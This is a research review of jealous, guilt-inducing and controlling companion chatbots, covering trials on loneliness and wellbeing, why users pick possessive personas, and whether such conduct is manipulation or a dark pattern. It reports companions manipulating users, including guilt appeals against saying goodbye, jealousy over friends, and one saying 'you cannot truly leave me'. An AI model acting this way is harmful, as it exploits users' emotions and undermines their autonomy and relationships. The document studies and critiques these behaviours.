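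Two other studies suggest that the main reasons people stay are more mundane. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users over time, and 108 of those who answered the second survey had stopped using the app. People who had used it most intensively at the start were more likely to have continued, but using it for companionship made no clear difference. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), young adults with AI partners named constant support as a key reason for staying. One said her companion answered "no matter when I message him". But people may not recognise every influence on their behaviour, and someone who stays out of guilt might well give love as the reason.

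## What do these behaviours do to users' wellbeing and relationships?

We don't know, because nobody seems to have run a trial that gives some people a jealous or guilt-inducing companion and others an easygoing one, then compares their wellbeing over several weeks. Existing trials vary other things, such as how warm a chatbot is or whether people use one at all. They suggest that a month of friendly chats has little effect on the average person's mental health, although it leaves some people sadder when the chats end.

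The missing trial would be feasible. Guingrich and Graziano, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), assigned people either to chat with Replika or to play games every day for three weeks, and monitored whether they did. Adding a third group, whose companion sulks about their friends, would test the effects of jealousy. The researchers would have to protect participants, as Kirk and colleagues did in the four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots described earlier. They gave participants a button for reporting harm, which participants pressed only for technical problems.

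### Two users of possessive characters

Chen and Hiniker's interviews come closest to the subject, though they can't establish cause. *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, their other paper on the same 16 people, describes how the relationships affected the rest of users' lives. The woman whose Character.AI boyfriend forbade her to wear a dress chatted with him for about two hours a day at first. Later she chatted from waking up until she fell asleep, skipped classes and stopped studying for exams. She also thought he had helped her with her worries and helped her understand how to talk to men.

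She came away meaning to avoid possessive partners. That is better than learning that control is normal, which a possessive companion could also teach a young person. But she disliked the possessiveness enough to end the relationship, and someone who stayed might learn something else. We also can't tell whether the possessiveness contributed to the missed classes, because the character's charm could have kept her chatting too.

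By contrast, the woman whose Maoxiang companion kept doubting her love said he had taught her what it really means to love someone, without "moral coercion". She had never been in a relationship before. The accusations may have been a small part of a relationship that was mostly kind. Or, with no human partner to compare him to, she may have come to see constant reassurance as part of love.

### A month with a warmer chatbot

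The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest in design to a test of these behaviours. The warm versions of their chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of their own and showed an interest in the user, so the results concern warmth rather than jealousy, guilt or control.

Each Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. On a 100-point scale, people who talked to warm versions of the chatbot scored 6 points higher than people who talked to cold ones. Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so we can treat the warmth as the cause. Some may have been sorry to lose a paid task, but everyone was paid the same.

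After the last session, people could choose whether to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Those who did had rated their sadness at 66 on average, compared with 36 among those who didn't. After a month with the chatbot, people were about twice as likely to say goodbye as people in a second trial who had used it only once.

The trial also measured wellbeing directly, because feeling sad at a parting isn't a mental health problem. Participants answered questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing before and after the month. The warm versions made no detectable difference compared with the cold ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in emotional health ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, equivalent to less than one point either way on an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points.

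The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed personal and emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who debated government policy. The difference is tiny, but it goes against the idea that confiding in a chatbot every day is good for you.

An average can also hide harm to a minority. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who get a warm version instead of a cold one. The estimate rises to one in 11 if those people also talk about personal matters instead of politics. The researchers identified the pattern from ratings of sadness and enjoyment, so it does not show that anyone lost sleep, friends or money.

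Cold goodbyes can also upset users, so an app that stopped sending guilt appeals would still need a kind way to say goodbye. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. The woman whose BIMOBIMO companion used to block her once told him angrily that she was going to bed, and she became even more upset when he just answered "Goodnight".

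### Time with other people

A jealous companion chatbot could lead users to lose friends and partners. Knox and colleagues suggested that users might see less of a friend to avoid its jealous reaction. Nobody seems to have measured this, but several studies have tested whether chatbots in general reduce the time people spend with each other.

*Love, Actually?* (2026), by Jiang and colleagues, is a randomised experiment on companion use and real-life romance. According to Chen and Hiniker's brief summary, it found that for some populations, investing in a relationship with a companion takes time and energy away from relationships with other people. Random assignment makes this causal evidence. But the summary doesn't give the size of the effect, identify the populations or mention how the companions behaved, so we can't use it to judge whether a jealous companion would take more time than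 a cheerful one.

Chatbots with no persona may also affect users' loneliness and social lives. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for fourteen days or one day. The two-week group met more people in person and spent more time socialising. They also became slightly less lonely (an estimated effect of −0.10), and the difference remained two weeks after they went back to using AI (−0.16).

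Of these people, 84% named productivity as their most frequent use of AI. Some said that during the break they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to a chatbot. Asking a colleague for help is also a chance to chat. So if companion users turn out to see fewer people than non-users, asking people for help less often could explain it, even if their characters never act jealous.

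*Living with AI Companions*, which surveyed Character.AI users twice about a year apart, found that people who were one standard deviation higher on intensity of chatbot use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each additional standard deviation of in-person time was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a loss of roughly 0.02 standard deviations of wellbeing, which is too small for anyone to notice in their own life.

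The order of events is also uncertain because the researchers measured all three in the same follow-up survey. Some people may have turned to Character.AI because they were already seeing less of their friends. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered that survey. Once the researchers accounted for earlier wellbeing and later use, how people had used the chatbot at the start didn't directly predict their wellbeing a year later.

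Romantic relationships raise the same problem. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates*, a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, found that 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly talked to a chatbot that played a romantic partner. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates*, most of these users hadn't fully told their human partner about it. They also tended to have less stable relationships and poorer communication.

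Two of Chen and Hiniker's participants show how this link could run in either direction, though a survey would count both as chatbot users with a troubled relationship. One turned to Character.AI when her boyfriend was already thinking of leaving her, and the character then became jealous of him. The other, the BIMOBIMO user, said that talking to her companion had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend, whom she called "probably the biggest victim of that".

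PsyPost's *Are AI lovers replacing real romantic partners* describes research that also found mixed effects. People whose virtual relationships met their emotional needs tended to be less interested in finding a human partner, especially if they were men. But virtual romance could also make people more confident. The man whose ChatGPT companion once brought up the possibility that he would stop talking to it said it had made him "a better boyfriend for the future".

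### Relief from loneliness, and how long it lasts

Many people start using a companion because they are lonely, and a conversation with one seems to help at the time. De Freitas, who also led the research on exit messages, reports with his colleagues in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) that talking to a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Erik Hermann, a marketing professor who didn't co-write the paper, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that it was the first rigorous causal evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness".

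That relief may not last. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a randomised study of 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted with a supportive AI "friend" and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

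These results are compatible, because a chatbot can cheer someone up for an evening without giving them a new friend, whereas a fellow student might become one. Kirk and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern. Warm versions of their chatbot improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than cold ones, and this advantage shrank over the month.

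The largest trial of ChatGPT use and loneliness, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is harder to interpret. It followed 981 people for four weeks. They spent at least five minutes a day on assigned tasks with ChatGPT, by voice or text (AI Frontiers, *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*). Those who used it most ended up lonelier, socialised less and showed more signs of emotional dependence.

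The researchers set only a minimum amount of use, and some participants chose to do far more, perhaps because they were having a bad month, so this result doesn't establish that heavy use causes harm. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, another summary, reports that participants became less lonely overall but also socialised less. It points out that the trial had no group without ChatGPT, so we can't be sure the chatbot caused either change.

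Surveys of people who already use companion chatbots tend to find lower wellbeing among those who rely on them most. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang et al., 2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users and found that those who came mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users, and the gap was wider among intensive users. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, a summary of the survey, reports the link as a correlation of −0.47, which would be strong. But Zhang's team used regression, so the number more likely means a gap of about half a point on the wellbeing scale, from a baseline of about 4.6.

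Lonely people may also be more likely to seek out companion chatbots. *Do AI companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), an article on an app maker's website, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. People who used social chatbots more became lonelier, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more. This cycle could occur even if the chatbot never made the user feel guilty.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) seeks stronger evidence of cause by comparing what people wrote on Reddit before and after they started using a companion such as Replika. This is a quasi-experiment, which resembles an experiment except that the researchers did not assign anyone to use a companion. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that the companions gave comfort in the short term, but that long-term use may harm people's wellbeing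 and their ability to handle real relationships.

The weakness of this method is that people often download a companion when something has gone wrong. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants did so after a break-up, and her posts would probably have become sadder around then even without the app. Comparing her with similar people who didn't download one helps, but only if the researchers can tell from her posts that she had been through a break-up.

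### Looking after a chatbot

Some Replika users came to feel obligations towards their chatbot, even when it ran on much older models. Laestadius and colleagues described these users in *Too human and not human enough* (2024), a study of mental health harms from emotional dependence on the app.

*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, an article by relationship researchers, suggests that if an app makes its chatbot seem needy and dependent on daily visits, users may feel obliged to tend to it constantly. The article also cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which those with better relationships with the chatbot showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The survey measured how good the relationship felt, not how needy the chatbot was, so it remains a reasonable guess that neediness encourages dependence.

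Time spent with a warm chatbot may make such a sense of duty more likely. After a month, Kirk and colleagues' participants with warm versions rated how conscious AI seemed 11 points higher out of 100, and their belief that AI really is conscious was 5 points higher. A single session had no clear effect on that belief. Most participants still thought AI wasn't conscious.

Caring for a companion can be enjoyable as well as burdensome. The Maoxiang user worried that her companion would be alone whenever she went back to the real world, so she told him she was pregnant, thinking a child could keep him company. They acted out check-ups and shopping for baby clothes, and talked excitedly about the future. She seems to have enjoyed this very much, although the need she was meeting existed only in the story.

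Users also feel guilty for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's messages. The woman with the jealous Character.AI companion felt guilty because she couldn't break away from a bond she thought was bad for her. A Kindroid user felt ashamed of lying to his artist friends, who strongly oppose AI. A study that measured only how guilty companion users feel would not distinguish these people from those whose chatbot begged them to stay.

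### Attached, addicted or neither?

Researchers disagree about what to call these bonds. In the May 2026 paper described earlier, De Freitas presents companions as something people both turn to for comfort and look after. But Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that these did not provide enough evidence of either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, according to Dolan (2026) in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*.

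In classic attachment theory, an attachment bond, such as a child's with a parent, has four functions. Chen and Hiniker's interviews include examples of all four.

| Function | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Wanting to stay close | A woman chatted with her Character.AI boyfriend from waking until she fell asleep |
| A safe haven in distress | A woman broke down before an exam, messaged her Character.AI companion and felt at peace |
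| A secure base for exploring | A woman said Replika's pep talks had helped her approach new people at college |
| Distress at separation | A woman couldn't stay away from her Maoxiang companion for even a few days |

These examples come from four different people. To show attachment, researchers would have to find all four functions in one person's bond with a companion, and preferably see them persist. Kirk and colleagues' trial covers one function well, but it measured distress at separation with a single question about feeling sad.

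Addiction means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other things or carrying on despite harm. Some chatbot users say this has happened to them. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts about it. According to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*, users said that chatbots dominated their thoughts, that they had tried and failed to quit, and that they felt distressed when they couldn't get access.

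The most common type was escapist role-play, in which users became absorbed in a fictional world and sometimes preferred it to their own lives. The other two types were companionship and a compulsion to keep asking questions. The researchers used Reddit partly because cases are relatively rare, so the posts are useful for describing symptoms but not for estimating how many users have them. We also can't tell from the posts whether clingy characters are harder to quit than relaxed ones.

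Part of the dispute comes from loose definitions. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, describes a study that defined AI addiction as excessive attachment combined with difficulty stopping. Under such a definition, the same questionnaire answers can count as evidence of both attachment and addiction. Impram and his colleagues criticise such definitions.

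People's reactions to losing a companion are just as open to interpretation. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users reported grief, anger and distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares this to withdrawal, but accepts that it may not be a diagnosable addiction. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* describes a man called Mike whose companion, Anne, disappeared when the app Soulmate shut down in 2023. "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life," he said. We wouldn't call a widower addicted for saying this, so Mike's distress may be grief rather than a sign of addiction.

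Impram and colleagues make a good case that the evidence was thin, but their review is not exhaustive, the logs of their original search are lost, and it covers work only up to 2025. It therefore leaves open whether some users do become attached or addicted. De Freitas's point about caregiving doesn't depend on the answer, because a guilt appeal needs only a feeling of responsibility, and someone can feel responsible for a neighbour's cat without being psychologically attached to it.

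### Who may be more at risk?

Researchers have named several groups of users who may be more vulnerable, but nobody seems to have tested whether a chatbot's jealous, guilt-inducing or controlling behaviour affects any of these groups more than other users. The evidence is about companions or chatbots in general.

The link between companion chatbot use and lower wellbeing is most consistent among people who are lonely or have little support offline. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* cites a study that linked intensive use and frequent self-disclosure to lower wellbeing, particularly among people with little offline support. This fits the 12-month study that Moen describes, in which loneliness and chatbot use reinforced each other. All of this evidence is correlational.

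A study by Heng and Zhang, covered in PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*, found that people who worry a lot about rejection, a trait called attachment anxiety, report more problematic chatbot use. According to Dolan, the link was stronger among people who saw the AI as humanlike. A companion that threatens to withdraw its affection might affect people with attachment anxiety most. This would be easy to test in the Harvard team's goodbye experiment by measuring attachment anxiety before the chat.

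Most of the evidence on teenagers comes from what they write about themselves. Namvarpour and colleagues found guilt and obligation in Reddit posts apparently by teenagers, and *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) used the same kind of source. Teenagers who post about a problem aren't typical, and without a comparable group of adults we can't say that teenagers are more vulnerable. It's still reasonable to be more careful with them, since many have no experience of a healthy relationship to compare with a possessive one.

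The time older adults spend with a chatbot may be a poor guide to their risk. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that two people can use conversational AI the same amount, one for casual enjoyment and the other to cope with distress.

The possible harm is more serious for people prone to psychosis, but the evidence is weaker. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, a viewpoint article that draws on early clinical observations, Treuer and Incze (2026) suggest that intensive chatbot use may reinforce unhealthy beliefs in vulnerable people and, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms. Families have also filed lawsuits blaming chatbots for deaths, and a later section covers these cases.

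Some people who aren't known to be ill hold odd beliefs about their companions. Four of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants wondered whether, or firmly believed that, their relationship could continue outside the computer, in this life or the next. One man was crying on his way home one night when he heard a noise and pulled over to check whether his companion had come looking for him. He later thought he had developed a fixation. We don't know whether the companions had encouraged such ideas.

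Companions may influence how people in treatment for mental health problems look after themselves, which can help or harm them a lot. One woman took her medication more regularly because her companion nudged her. A man with anxiety stopped his medication and therapy after his companion helped him manage stress, and he was happy with the result. His account can't show whether stopping was safe, but it suggests that a controlling companion could have a lot of influence over someone who trusted it.

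Nobody seems to have studied survivors of controlling relationships, though they are an obvious group to study. The man whose companion made him "a better boyfriend" had previously dated a woman who disliked him talking to anyone else. The companion's encouragement to live his own life confused him at first, but he came to see it as a way of helping him move on from that situation. A jealous persona could have subjected him to similar behaviour again.

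## Why do some people choose possessive characters?

Some people pick a jealous boyfriend from a list of characters, or write one themselves, because they want a story about possessive love. In fiction, a possessive lover brings danger, drama and constant proof that somebody wants you. Such characters are popular on Character.AI, but it is less clear why people choose them, because the research on motives mostly covers role-play in general or readers of romance novels.

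### How common possessive personas are

Kieserman and colleagues analysed two English-language samples from the 5.8 million characters they collected from Character.AI between April and August 2025. The popular sample combines the 1,000 characters with the most messages and the 1,000 with the most upvotes, for a total of 1,468 after removing duplicates. The other sample is 1,000 characters picked at random.

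| What the persona describes | Popular | Random |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship, or the prospect of one | 63% | 51% |
| A power imbalance | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |

A persona can count in more than one row. Unhealthy attachment, which includes jealous and controlling characters, was one of the easier categories to code because the researchers could look for telltale adjectives. Power was harder to judge. For instance, it isn't obvious whether a bodyguard has more power than the person he guards.

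The violence row also includes characters who would kill for the user, and one described as "Violent to everyone but you", so we can't read 22% as the share of characters who hurt the user.

If the random sample is typical of the whole collection, about half a million personas describe unhealthy attachment. The share is twice as high among popular characters, partly because more of them are romantic. But romance doesn't explain the whole gap. If nearly all the possessive characters are also romantic, there are about 29 possessive characters per 100 romantic ones in the popular sample and 18 per 100 in the random one.

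This still doesn't prove that jealousy makes a character popular. Message totals count heavy users many times, and characters near the top of a list attract more people because of their position. Someone who picks a mafia boss for his looks may get a jealous character without having wanted one.

The figures cover only what creators wrote, which is their main limitation. Kieserman and colleagues leave open whether a violent persona always produces a violent chatbot, and the same uncertainty applies to jealous personas.

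The personas give a clue to the appeal. One character with 38 million message exchanges is described as someone who "Can be harsh, but is much nicer to you", and he is clingy and would kill for the user. He is frightening, but he makes an exception for the user, and his possessiveness shows the user that he does.

### The yandere

"Yandere" combines the Japanese words *yanderu* (to be mentally or emotionally ill) and *deredere* (lovey-dovey). An early example is Yukako Yamagishi, introduced in the manga *JoJo's Bizarre Adventure* in 1992, who kidnaps the boy she loves. The type became popular in the 2000s through manga, anime and visual novels, which are games based mostly on text and choices. The best-known yandere is probably Yuno Gasai of *Future Diary* (2006), who stalks a boy and kills to keep him alive.

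Most yandere are female. On Character.AI, though, 87% of the popular personas that mention gender include at least one male character, so possessive characters there are probably more often male.

Two games come closer to what a chatbot does. In *Yandere Simulator*, which has had public test versions since 2014, the player is the yandere, a schoolgirl who gets rid of anyone who might attract the boy she loves. In *Doki Doki Literature Club!* (2017), a parody of dating games, the player is the target. A character called Monika tampers with the game's files to make her rivals mentally unstable, then talks to the player directly. The scene is unsettling, but a writer planned it in advance, and it ends when the player deletes Monika's file.

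### What users say they get from it

Kieserman and colleagues also studied 2,078 Reddit posts by Character.AI users. They reworded the quotations so that nobody could trace the posters. The posts discuss role-play in general, so they are only indirect evidence of why someone would want a possessive character.

Some users had never felt loved or looked after by a partner and wanted to. A character who can't bear to share them offers that feeling in a strong form.

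Others wanted a better story. One complained that a favourite character had become passive. Another enjoyed not knowing what the chatbot would say, because the plot no longer depended on one person's ideas. A third was trying to teach the model that real relationships aren't always happy. A jealous Rowan wants something, so the user doesn't have to invent all the conflict, as they would if Rowan agreed to everything.

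Some people also use chatbots to rehearse difficult situations. One user acted out situations that had previously set off mental health episodes, and described the chatbot as a safe, controlled place to practise better ways of coping. Someone who once lived with a jealous partner could practise saying no in the same way. But similar scenes can shock people who didn't ask for them. Another user posted a screenshot of a chatbot describing sexual coercion and warned anyone with similar triggers not to read it.

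*The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct example of someone choosing a jealous character. It draws on interviews with 30 people, mostly young women, who had romantic relationships with AI and belonged to a community on the Chinese social network RedNote. One woman had left a boyfriend who got jealous easily, wanted control and was sometimes violent. She missed him, though she didn't like to admit it. After reading that people could "tame" an AI, she reluctantly gave her companion his personality.

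Over time she turned the character into what she called a "guiding partner". She said she had contemplated suicide after the break-up but was now confident, and calmer when dealing with complaints at work.

This is only one woman's account, and taming the character may have helped her more than its jealousy did. A kind companion might have done as much good, but it wouldn't have let her say what she never got to say to her ex and then watch the character change.

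### Why readers enjoy dark romance

In dark romance novels, the hero may stalk, imprison or rape the heroine, and the couple still end up happy together. The genre has a large and mostly enthusiastic readership. *Dark-Romance-Bücher zwischen Leselust und Moralpanik* (Döring, 2025) reports that the novel *Haunting Adeline*, in which a murderous stalker pursues the heroine, has more than 500,000 ratings of four or five stars on Goodreads.

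Döring, who defends the genre, writes that the hero typically tells the heroine she belongs to him now. From a real man, this would be a sign of an unhealthy wish for control. In the novels, it is often also a promise that he belongs only to her and will let nobody hurt her. He also tends to reform and become a respectful partner by the end.

On this account, the books let women who live with the threat of male violence explore it in a story that ends well. Fantasies of being overpowered are common, and having one doesn't mean wanting it to happen.

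Readers also know what they are buying. In *Happily Ever After?/Happily Ever After!*, Kvistad (2026) points out that the label "dark" is both a warning and an advertisement. Fans can buy merchandise with the slogan "I use trigger warnings as a check list". The label also marks the book as fantasy, so neither author nor reader has to approve of what the hero does.

One of Kvistad's examples is Sam Mariano's *Descent*, whose hero keeps a woman captive simply because he wants to. Mariano warned readers beforehand that the book depicts rape and that the hero isn't sorry. Readers who go on have therefore agreed to read about what happens to the heroine, even though she has no say in it.

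### Does it change what readers want from a partner?

Döring thinks novels are unlikely to seriously distort people's view of relationships, because readers have already learned about relationships from parents, friends, school and their own lives. In surveys, readers of erotic fiction mostly say that it relaxes them and makes them feel sexually empowered. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on theory and readers' own reports, and people may not notice that a story has changed what they expect.

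It is also weaker for the youngest users. Kieserman and colleagues found that a fifth of the popular personas they coded involved a school, which they take as a sign of a young audience. The data are from before Character.AI banned users under 18.

Some readers do take romance as a guide to life. Kvistad notes that fans discuss which parts of the books they would and wouldn't like to experience themselves. This suggests that they choose what to take from the books, though they may not always choose well.

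The statistical evidence is thin, and most of it isn't about dark romance.

- **Violent erotica.** Women who found stories about non-consensual sex more arousing also tended to believe more myths about sexual assault, according to research summarised by Petrova (2026), in *Psychological factors predict women’s interest in violent erotica*. The stories may have encouraged the beliefs, or the beliefs may have made the stories more appealing.
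- **Romance in general.** *Reading Romance Fiction*, based on two surveys of undergraduate women, had mixed results. Those who had read romance for many years believed more strongly that couples can develop sexual compatibility. Those who currently read it most often had lower sexual self-esteem.
- **Jealousy as a sign of love.** *It’s a Feeling That Makes You Do Anything* cites a study of 275 heterosexual women. Romantic beliefs, such as mistaking jealousy and control for love, went with romanticising the things people do to hold on to a partner. This matters for possessive characters, but it doesn't show that the women got the idea from fiction.

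None of these studies gave some volunteers dark romance and others a different genre for a few months, then asked both groups what they would accept from a partner. An experiment like that could settle more of this question.

### How a character differs from a book

Even if dark romance is harmless, a possessive chatbot may not be. The hero of *Descent* imprisons another character, but the chatbot Rowan accuses the user, and Sam may be a real friend of the user's.

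A user also has more control over the story than a reader does. The user can rewrite Rowan's persona, ask for a different reply or leave the scene, while a reader of *Descent* can't let the heroine out of the house. That control is an advantage for someone who wants to experience jealousy safely.

A happy ending is harder to get from a chatbot than from a novel, where the writer can make a jealous man change for good by the last chapter. A chatbot's story has no last chapter, and as long as Rowan's persona includes jealousy, he can apologise movingly on Tuesday and sulk again on Wednesday. The woman who based a companion on her ex got a reformed version of him because she made the changes herself.

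Warnings also work less well for chatbots than for books. Mariano knew what was in her book when she warned readers about it, but nobody can check a chatbot's replies before the model writes them. Kieserman and colleagues suggest that Character.AI could let users hide intimate characters, or add trigger warnings like those on the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own. They also think somebody would have to audit the replies. A warning might have helped the woman whose companion forbade her to wear a dress, but only if the companion's creator had added one.

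Unlike a book, a chatbot can also contact someone who hasn't opened it. One of the people Pang and colleagues interviewed said she knew her companion was "just a server", but when her phone buzzed and he asked about her day, "the butterflies in my stomach are entirely real". Another felt that a companion really existed because it remembered their conversations about films and art exhibitions. Memory and notifications make a loving character more convincing, and they would do the same for a jealous one. Someone who chooses jealous Rowan for a story on Saturday night hasn't obviously agreed to get messages from him during dinner with Sam on Friday.

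On an app that limits free messages, as BIMOBIMO did, a long argument with a character can cost the user extra, whereas a novel costs the same however much the couple argue.

Finally, *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) reports that creators can delete or hide a character that other people are attached to. An update to the model can also change the character's personality. One of Pang and colleagues' interviewees said it was as if a customer service representative were "wearing his face".

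Users can be possessive too. One person in the privacy study was upset to see other people post about their happy moments with "my character".

### When the author loses control

People who write their own character know what is in the script, so they might seem the safest. *'My Dataset of Love'* (Wang, Pang and Hui, 2025), an earlier study with 12 interviewees, found that the human usually has the dominant role in a romance with an AI. Many of the 30 people in the later study began in that role. One called herself the director and her companion an actor, and changed his replies when he didn't follow the story.

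Users were sometimes hurt by a character's behaviour even when they knew they had written it themselves. One woman modelled her companion on a man she had a crush on, and wrote in the instructions that he didn't like her back. When she asked to be the companion's girlfriend, it said no, and she felt as if the real man were rejecting her again.

As some users became more attached to their companions, they grew uncomfortable about being in charge of them. One woman, who used ChatGPT, felt that even giving her companion a prompt was like bullying him. She and five others deleted their instructions so that their companions could be independent people. But a chatbot's training and any system prompt from the company still affect how it behaves without a user's instructions, so these users probably gave the company more say over their companions' behavior.

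The ChatGPT user's companion sounds much like a controlling partner. He demanded the data from her smartwatch and scolded her for overworking. He asked how long she would stay interested in him before she found a more advanced AI. He told her that she might think she was in control, but he always had been, because "you cannot truly leave me". Pang and colleagues don't say whether this happened before or after she deleted the prompts, so we can't tell whether the deletion caused it.

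A woman said her Character.AI companion demanded commitments from her. She said she often found herself apologising and felt she was losing her "sense of agency". A man's companion went quiet when he mentioned going out with female friends, then said she hoped he wouldn't forget her. He felt as if he were betraying her.

Only a few of the 30 described the AI as having power over them, and it is unclear how many of those few had written a possessive character. More said they wanted an equal relationship. One woman bullied her companion over trivial things because she enjoyed his constant apologies. She said she had also become more selfish with her friends.

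Pang and colleagues explain these different outcomes by arguing that an AI companion amplifies whatever the user brings to it. For example, the woman who kept apologising to her companion already tended to admit fault in everyday life. The idea is plausible, but it's too easy to apply afterwards, because any change in a user, whether towards confidence or submissiveness, can be attributed to a trait she already had. To test it, researchers would have to measure people's tendency to blame themselves before they meet a jealous character, and then see who ends up apologising to him.

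## Is simulated jealousy manipulation, and is it a dark pattern?

A companion chatbot that makes people feel guilty for saying goodbye is manipulating them on two of the four accounts of manipulation compared here, and it fits most definitions of a dark pattern. Jealousy is harder to judge. A jealous character that someone picked for a story is usually neither manipulative nor a dark pattern, unless it interferes with the user's real friendships or resists the user's attempts to leave. The case for applying either label is stronger when a company made the character jealous to keep people chatting.

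These accounts aren't about jealous chatbots, and their examples are closer to guilt than to jealousy. Research on dark patterns does cover companion chatbots, but it deals more with guilt and neediness than with jealousy.

### Four test cases

It is easier to compare the accounts on the same examples.

- A company writes jealousy into its character's instructions, as xAI apparently did with Ani. A subscriber who has never seen the instructions mentions a date, and the character swears at him.
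- A user says goodnight, and the companion replies, "Please don't leave, I need you!"
- A user who wants a story about possessive love reads Rowan's persona, sees "He gets jealous easily" and picks him for that reason.
- Nobody wrote jealousy into the character, but after a few weeks it begins to complain whenever the user mentions Sam.

### What counts as manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's influential account, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by finding and exploiting weak points in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by asking themselves why they made the choice.

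Manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion. Someone who persuades you gives you arguments or offers that you can weigh. Someone who coerces you leaves you only one acceptable option, but you know what they are doing. Someone who manipulates you deliberately interferes with your decision without your knowledge.

The philosopher Robert Noggle looks instead at what the influence does to a person's mind. In 1996, he compared beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, desires should be for things we have reason to want, and emotions should fit the situation. A manipulator moves a lever away from what the manipulator considers its ideal setting. Lying does this to beliefs, and making someone feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong does it to emotions.

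In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels. Klenk counts this as manipulation even though Janice can see what her father is doing. Noggle's account has trouble with this example too, because the father sincerely thinks that Janice ought to feel guilty.

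Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. A person acts manipulatively if they

1. use some method to get another person to do, think or feel something, and
2. don't care whether that method shows the other person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Influence is "careless" in this sense if the influencer would have used the same method even if it revealed no reasons, so someone can plan careless influence in great detail. A companion app might send "Your interview is at nine, so you may want to sleep" because that gives the user a reason to stop chatting. An app that instead sends whatever message gets the most replies is influencing its users carelessly, even when one of its messages happens to contain a good reason.

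This definition is broad enough to cover parents who steer small children without explaining why, and a lot of ordinary selling. Klenk accepts this, and doesn't think all manipulation is wrong.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) addresses a different problem, that an AI system might manipulate people even though its designers never meant it to. The paper discusses four factors.

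- Incentive: the behaviour earned the system more reward during training.
- Intent: the system behaves as though it were planning how to reach a goal.
- Covertness: people don't know how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: people end up worse off.

Their definition uses only the first three. A system is manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone, intentionally and covertly. The words "as if" let researchers apply the definition without deciding whether a machine can intend anything.

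### What makes a design a dark pattern

The term "dark pattern" originally referred to website designs intended to trick people, for example into buying something they didn't want. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer proposed a broader definition in 2021, which Rauh and colleagues adopted for their review of five companion apps. The broader definition doesn't depend on the designer's intentions. In Rauh's wording, a dark pattern is an interface that alters users' choices or manipulates the information they get, in a way that benefits the designer at the expense of users' welfare.

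The term "dark pattern" easily fits a huge "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". It fits a chatbot's replies less neatly, because "Please don't leave" doesn't move or hide the button that closes the app. But a chatbot's interface consists largely of sentences, and this one makes leaving feel like hurting someone, which changes the user's choice much as a misleading button would.

The requirement that the designer benefits is more of a problem. The goodbye experiments suggest that guilt appeals might drive away more users than they keep. If so, the definition may not cover them, even though they are just as unpleasant for users.

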